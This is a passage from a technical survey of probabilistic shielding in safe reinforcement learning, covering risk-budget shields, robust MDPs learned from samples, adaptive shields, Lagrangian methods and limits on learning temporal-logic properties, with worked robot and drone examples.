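*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that does enforce progress. It handles all ω-regular properties, including "visit the charging station infinitely often". The shield uses a strategy template, which is a compact description of many successful strategies. The template lists the actions that the agent must never take and those that it must not postpone forever. The shield then shifts the probabilities in the agent's policy towards the required actions that the agent has been postponing.

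A parameter γ sets the strength of this shift, and the user can change it while the system is running. A robot with a low battery might need a high γ to reach its charging station soon, while a low γ leaves it freer to do its main task. Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough γ keeps the expected reward arbitrarily close to the best possible, if the agent can travel between any two states from which it can satisfy the property.

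The shield needs only the graph of possible transitions, but it can guarantee only properties that the agent can satisfy on every run or with probability 1. It could make the robot eventually leave the two rooms, but it could not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal, because the best achievable probability is 0.9. It also cannot enforce a goal probability of at least 0.75 together with a crash probability of at most 0.04.

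None of these shields enforces numerical bounds of both kinds. One obstacle is choosing a replacement action. The safest action is always an acceptable replacement when there is a single safety bound, but there may be no such action when there are two bounds. The robot's short route, for example, gives the best chance of reaching the goal but is also the only way to crash. The shield would have to take the replacement from a scheduler that meets both bounds, such as the one that takes the short route with probability 0.3 and the long route otherwise. After the agent has made some choices of its own, the shield would also have to check whether any scheduler can still meet both bounds, which is a new multi-objective query.

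## Learning under a shield when the probabilities are unknown

A learning agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities, and it learns by trying actions that may be dangerous. One can constrain its training, put a shield between the agent and its environment, or check the policy after training. These approaches require different knowledge and give different guarantees.

### Constrained training, shields and later checks

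A constrained MDP gives each action a cost as well as a reward. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit. Safety can be expressed this way by setting the cost of each action to the probability that it leads directly into a disaster state, where the run ends. The expected total cost is then the probability of disaster.

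With a known model, this is the linear program of expected visits again. It maximises the sum of reward(s, a) · y(s, a), and one extra constraint keeps the sum of cost(s, a) · y(s, a) within the limit. If the drone earns 1 for a delivery and may crash with probability at most 0.05, the solution is the familiar even mix of direct route and detour. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that if there is a single safety limit, the rewards are undiscounted and an optimal policy exists, then some optimal policy makes one random choice at the start and then follows one of two deterministic policies.

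Learning algorithms without a model often use a penalty instead. These Lagrangian methods subtract λ times the cost from the reward, and raise λ during training whenever the cost is too high. For the drone, flying direct then earns 0.9 − 0.1λ on average and the detour earns 0.5. The two are equal at λ = 4, which is also the weight that avoiding a crash had in the drone's certificate. Below 4, the best policy always flies direct and breaks the bound, while above 4 it always takes the detour and leaves the permitted risk unused. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) points out that these methods can converge towards a safe policy but don't guarantee safety during training or for the policy they return.

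Checking the policy after training puts no restrictions on how the agent learns. A model checker computes the finished policy's probability of disaster. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) uses PRISM in this way to compare learned policies. The check can show that a policy is unsafe, but it doesn't repair the policy or prevent accidents during training.

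| Method | What it needs | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a joint query | full model | whether any scheduler can meet the bounds |
| Linear program for a constrained MDP | full model and rewards | the best policy within the limit |
| Lagrangian training | trial runs | no formal bound |
| Training under a safe shield | model of everything that affects safety | the safety bound, for every policy the agent tries |
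| Checking after training | model and finished policy | the probability of disaster under that policy |

### A risk budget in the state

The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, keeps the probability of disaster at or below a bound p while the agent learns to maximise its reward. The construction has five steps:

1. For each state s, compute β(s), an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of disaster from s. It is 1 in disaster states. In every other state, some action must have an average β over its next states of at most β(s).
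2. Add a budget x to the state: the probability of disaster that the agent may still incur from there. It starts at p.
3. Let the agent choose the probabilities of its actions and also a budget v(t) for every possible next state t, with v(t) at least β(t).
4. Accept the choice only if the average of v(t) over the next states is at most x.
5. Train the agent in this enlarged system with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

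Step 1 needs an upper bound, so the team used interval iteration instead of ordinary value iteration. The condition on β ensures that the agent always has an acceptable choice, since it can take the action from step 1 and set every v(t) to β(t).

To show that the shield is safe, we count a run that ends in disaster as staying there with budget 1. All other budgets are at least 0, so the expected budget after n steps is at least the probability that disaster has happened by then. Step 4 prevents the expected budget from rising, so this probability never exceeds p.

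The two-room robot shows how the budget works in a loop. Suppose the robot may crash with probability at most 0.04. It starts in room p with budget 0.04 and takes the short route, which crashes with probability 0.1, with probability 0.4. The crash state needs budget 1 and the other next states can have budget 0, so the average budget after this step is 0.4 · 0.1 · 1 = 0.04. If the robot moves to q instead, it arrives with budget 0, so it can return to p but can no longer take the short route there. The budget is therefore the memory that, as shown earlier, the robot needs to avoid taking the same risk again.

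If the robot then takes the long route from q, it reaches the goal with probability 0.4 · 0.9 + 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.78. This meets the ambitious query's bound of 0.75, but the shield guarantees only the bound on crashes. The robot's training determines whether it learns to reach the goal this often.

Conversely, if β is exact, the shield admits every safe policy. For any such policy, the budget after each history can be set to the policy's own probability of disaster from that point. Each budget then equals the expected budget after the next step, and none falls below the lowest achievable probability of disaster, so the shield admits the policy.

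If β is slightly too high, the shield may exclude some safe policies. Let e be the largest error in β. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) show that, for undiscounted total rewards between −B and B, the loss of expected reward is at most 2B · e / (e + p − β(initial state)). With e = 0.001, p = 0.05, β(initial state) = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss is at most about 0.05.

The 2025 experiments covered environments with 81 to about 100,000 states and safety bounds from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent, trained with the standard algorithm PPO, stayed safe throughout training. In the grid worlds, it also reached a reward of 1 or almost 1. Two established constrained-learning methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, appeared to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good reward in every environment. Shielding slowed learning most in a bridge-crossing task, where the agent had to find a way around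 lava instead of walking straight to the goal. The team notes that the environments had only trivial end components, which made interval iteration simple.

### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

The coin example behind the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues illustrates the effect of the budget. Each outcome of the toss leads to a choice between a careful and a fatal action, and the bound is 0.5.

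The enlarged system requires the agent to assign budgets to "heads" and "tails" before the toss. Their average can be at most 0.5, so they can add up to at most 1:

| Budget for heads | Budget for tails | Highest permitted probability of the fatal action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in heads, 0 in tails |
| 0 | 1 | 0 in heads, 1 in tails |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 in each |

Suppose a policy takes the fatal action with probability f in "heads" and g in "tails". It is safe exactly when f + g ≤ 1, and then it can declare f and g as its budgets. An agent that always takes the fatal action in both states would have to declare budgets of 1 and 1, which the shield rejects before the toss. In the earlier picture, each pair of budgets is a rectangle inside the triangle of safe policies. A shield without declared budgets allows only one rectangle. Declaring budgets lets the agent choose any of the rectangles,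 which together cover the triangle.

The difference is in the shield's input. The shields of Heck and colleagues receive only the history and the next proposed choice, so in "heads" they cannot distinguish two agents that differ only in "tails". The budget shield also receives the current budget and a declared budget for every possible next state, including the states that chance will not select. It can therefore distinguish, in "heads", two agents that plan differently for "tails".

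The results also use different notions of permissiveness. The positive theorem guarantees that, for every safe policy of the original MDP, the shield accepts a counterpart in the enlarged system. It does not guarantee that the shield leaves the original policy unchanged. An agent trained in the enlarged system learns to set its budgets. To set them for an existing policy, someone has to compute the policy's risk after every history, which amounts to verifying it.

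This matters in practice because the 2026 implementation simplifies the choice of budgets. The agent chooses its actions, and the program then adds the same margin to β in every next state. In the coin example, both budgets are therefore always 0.5, so the shield blocks the safe policy that always takes the fatal action in "heads" and never in "tails". Because a fixed rule sets the budgets, the shield's decisions again depend only on the history and the proposed action, so the impossibility theorem applies.

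### Sets of probabilities learned from samples

The 2025 shield requires the exact probabilities of everything that affects safety. Its 2026 extension replaces each distribution with a set of distributions that very likely contains the true one. In the resulting model, called a robust MDP, guarantees must hold even if an adversary picks the worst distribution from the set at every step.

The program builds the sets from simulator samples. For each action in each state, it counts how often each next state occurs. It then uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which is based on the exact binomial distribution, to turn the counts into an interval for each transition probability. If there are m transitions and each interval misses the true value with probability at most τ, all the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − mτ. The program then computes β for the worst case and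 uses the worst-case average in step 4 of the shield.

For example, suppose 100 simulated direct flights of the drone include 10 crashes. A 95% interval for the crash probability runs from about 0.049 to 0.176. The shield has to use the upper end, 0.176, so under a bound of 0.05 the drone may fly direct with probability at most 0.28, although 0.5 would be safe if the true crash probability is 0.1. If 10,000 flights include 1,000 crashes, the upper end falls to about 0.106, which raises the limit to 0.47.

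If the sets contain the true distributions, every policy that the shield accepts meets the bound in the real system, during and after training. A confidence of 95% means there is at most a 5% chance that the samples were misleading enough for the shield's guarantee to fail.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six environments with an overall confidence of 95%, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. One was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent had to avoid a ghost with probability at least 0.95. Another was a grid where an agent that stepped on a bomb had to reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step. The agent had to obey this rule with probability at least 0.99. Tracking the rule required a 22-state automaton, which enlarged the model from 225 to 4,950 states.

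The robust shields met the required probabilities in all the tests, and as samples increased, their rewards rose towards those of a shield built from the true probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned good rewards but frequently broke the bound when samples were few. With too few samples, the robust method sometimes couldn't produce a shield at all, as in a version of Pac-Man with slippery floors.

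The evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof, since the team evaluated each policy on only 15 episodes and repeated the training three times. A policy that obeyed the bomb rule with probability 0.97 would still have about a one in four chance of completing all 45 episodes without a violation.

### What a learner must know about end components

Errors in the probabilities leave the end components unchanged, but overlooking a transition can change them. Suppose each move between the robot's two rooms carries a 0.001 chance of falling down a shaft. The rooms then don't form an end component, and a robot that keeps moving eventually falls with probability 1. A learner that samples each of the two moves 100 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing a fall, in which case it would conclude that the robot can stay safe forever.

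Intervals alone don't solve this problem. After 100 moves without a fall, a 95% interval for the probability of falling still reaches 0.036. More samples lower this limit but never bring it to 0. If an adversary can choose even a tiny positive probability of falling at every step, the robot will eventually fall, so in the worst case no loop is safe.

One remedy is to assume that the graph of possible transitions is known, and another is to assume a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. With such a bound, if the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is below p_min, so no other transition is possible. For example, if p_min is 0.01 and a move leads to the same room every time, 368 samples are enough to rule out any other outcome at this confidence level. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested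 their shield under both assumptions.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that safety properties have no PAC (probably approximately correct) learning algorithm. With high probability, such an algorithm would use a poor policy only a limited number of times, and the limit could depend only on the size of the system and the required accuracy. No such limit works for the shaft, because the chance of falling could be too small for the learner to notice in time. The paper also cites a more general result for linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for properties such as "every request is eventually answered". An LTL property has a PAC algorithm only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

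Learning in the limit is still possible, because the algorithm does not have to succeed by any fixed time. The 2021 paper left open whether some algorithm converges to an optimal policy for every LTL property. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) showed that one does, by translating each property into a long-run average reward.

Most algorithms with finite-time guarantees therefore require extra knowledge. According to the survey in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), the algorithm in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) needs the graph, while others need the smallest transition probability or a simulator that can start from any state.

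The graph determines the end components but not the probabilities of leaving them for different destinations. If two exits each have a probability of about one in a billion, it takes billions of steps to find out which is more likely. So the number of samples Fu and Topcu's algorithm needs grows with a time horizon as well as with the size of the model.

End components also define the learner's goal, which is to reach an "accepting" maximal end component in the product of the MDP with an automaton for the property. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) defines an end component as accepting if it contains states from every set that a run must visit infinitely often, so satisfying the property amounts to reaching one. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses the same reduction and assumes that the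 minimum transition probability is known.

### Updating the shield during training

Sampling every action in a simulator avoids real accidents, but not every system has such a simulator. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues instead collect the data from the agent's own training. Their method assumes the graph is known and learns only the probabilities. By default, it recomputes the estimates and the shield every 1,000 episodes.

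The shield allows an action if the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with an estimated probability of at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the actions whose estimated probability is within 0.01 of the highest. On 5% of steps, the agent takes a random action that the shield doesn't restrict. Without this exception, the shield would block actions merely because little was known about them, and the agent would never collect the data to show that they were safe.

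Brorholt and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the probabilities. Only the intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, have a guarantee for finite data. The default method adjusts an initial interval as data arrive and is correct only in the limit, if the agent keeps trying every transition. The agent starts with a shield based on no data and gets the first one based on data after 1,000 episodes.

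Even then, this memoryless shield does not guarantee a limit on the total risk, because it does not account for risks the agent has already taken. The random actions add further risk during training.

The team ran each configuration 100 times, then used PRISM to compute how safe the final policies were. In the "crossroads" environment, one road is safe and the other gives a higher reward but has a small risk at each of 100 steps. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. The default adaptive shield reduced this to 0%, but the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In "gravity", where the agent visits checkpoints near a dangerous well, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 99.2% to 3.9%. The reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27, while it was 19.86 with a shield that used the true probabilities.

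The results were worse for an aircraft that must avoid another plane, where the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the intended 5%. The other plane moves at random, so its behaviour took longer to learn, and the shield mostly used its fallback rule. The agent had also visited high-reward states more often, so their intervals were narrower and they seemed safer than alternatives it had visited less.

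The settings also affected safety and reward. In "crossroads", with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the policy was as unsafe as it was without a shield, because the risk builds up over 100 steps. In "gravity", updating the shield every 250 episodes gave no unsafe episodes but a reward of −2.32. Updating it every 2,000 episodes raised the reward to 12.92 and the share of unsafe episodes to 8.2%.

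### Learning with several temporal objectives

Combining several LTL objectives into one formula gives a learner a different problem from bounding the probability of each objective separately. The formula "A and B" requires the same run to satisfy both properties, whereas separate bounds may let some runs satisfy A and others B. For example, no run can both visit one state infinitely often and eventually stay in another forever, but a scheduler may still satisfy each property with probability 0.5.

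Another approach is to rank the objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts with all policies, keeps those within a tolerance ε₁ of the best value for the first objective, then keeps the best of these for the second, and so on. Suppose the drone's first objective is to avoid crashing and its second is to deliver. With no tolerance, it must never fly direct, so it delivers with probability 0.5. With ε₁ = 0.05, it may crash with probability up to 0.05 and can deliver with probability 0.7.

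In this example the ranking is equivalent to a constrained MDP, because the lowest possible crash probability is 0. If some crashes were unavoidable, the same tolerance would allow a higher total risk. A designer who needs a fixed bound would have to know the lowest possible crash probability before choosing the tolerance.

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), the agent first maximises the probability of satisfying a temporal property and then, among the policies that do so, maximises the long-run average reward. The method learns without a model or resets and converges if the agent can travel between any two states, so the whole MDP is one end component. It also requires a property that no finite beginning of a run can violate, such as "visit the charging station infinitely often". This excludes properties such as "never crash".

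### The lack of a trustworthy finite model

All the shields above depend on a finite model, which a real robot or vehicle doesn't come with. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that assuming known safety dynamics is strong, though most work on shielding does so. Heck and colleagues likewise describe shields as enforcing safety within the assumed model.

One reply is that the model only needs to include what affects safety. The Pac-Man maze in the 2026 experiments has 28 free cells, so there are up to 2^28 arrangements of coins for each position of the agent and the ghost. Coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the agent, and without them the model has only 4,624 states. The full system can be infinite as long as the reduced model is finite.

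However, the simplification must be exact. Suppose direct flights crash with probability 0.02 in calm weather and 0.18 in a storm, but the model leaves out the weather. If half the sample flights take place in storms, the estimate approaches 0.1 and its interval becomes very narrow as the data grow. The shield would then use a risk of about 0.1 even during a storm, when the true risk is 0.18. More samples of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the intervals account only for sampling error, not for missing states.

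Another approach, ProSh, does without the model. It keeps the risk budget but replaces β with a neural network, the critic, that learns to estimate the lowest expected future cost of each action. It works with continuous states and needs no simulator. It guarantees that the expected discounted cost exceeds the initial budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs and Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions.

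This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the possible excess is 20, while the cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10. Measuring Δ would also require the true minimum costs, which are unknown without a model. The proof that the shielded policies include a nearly optimal one applies only to deterministic environments.

ProSh did better in experiments than the bound suggests. Across six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two tasks and after a short initial period on two more. On the other two, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, it occasionally exceeded the limit but was safer than every competitor except PPO-Saute, which earned almost no reward there. These results support using such a shield when no reliable model is available, but they don't establish a probability bound for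 a new system.
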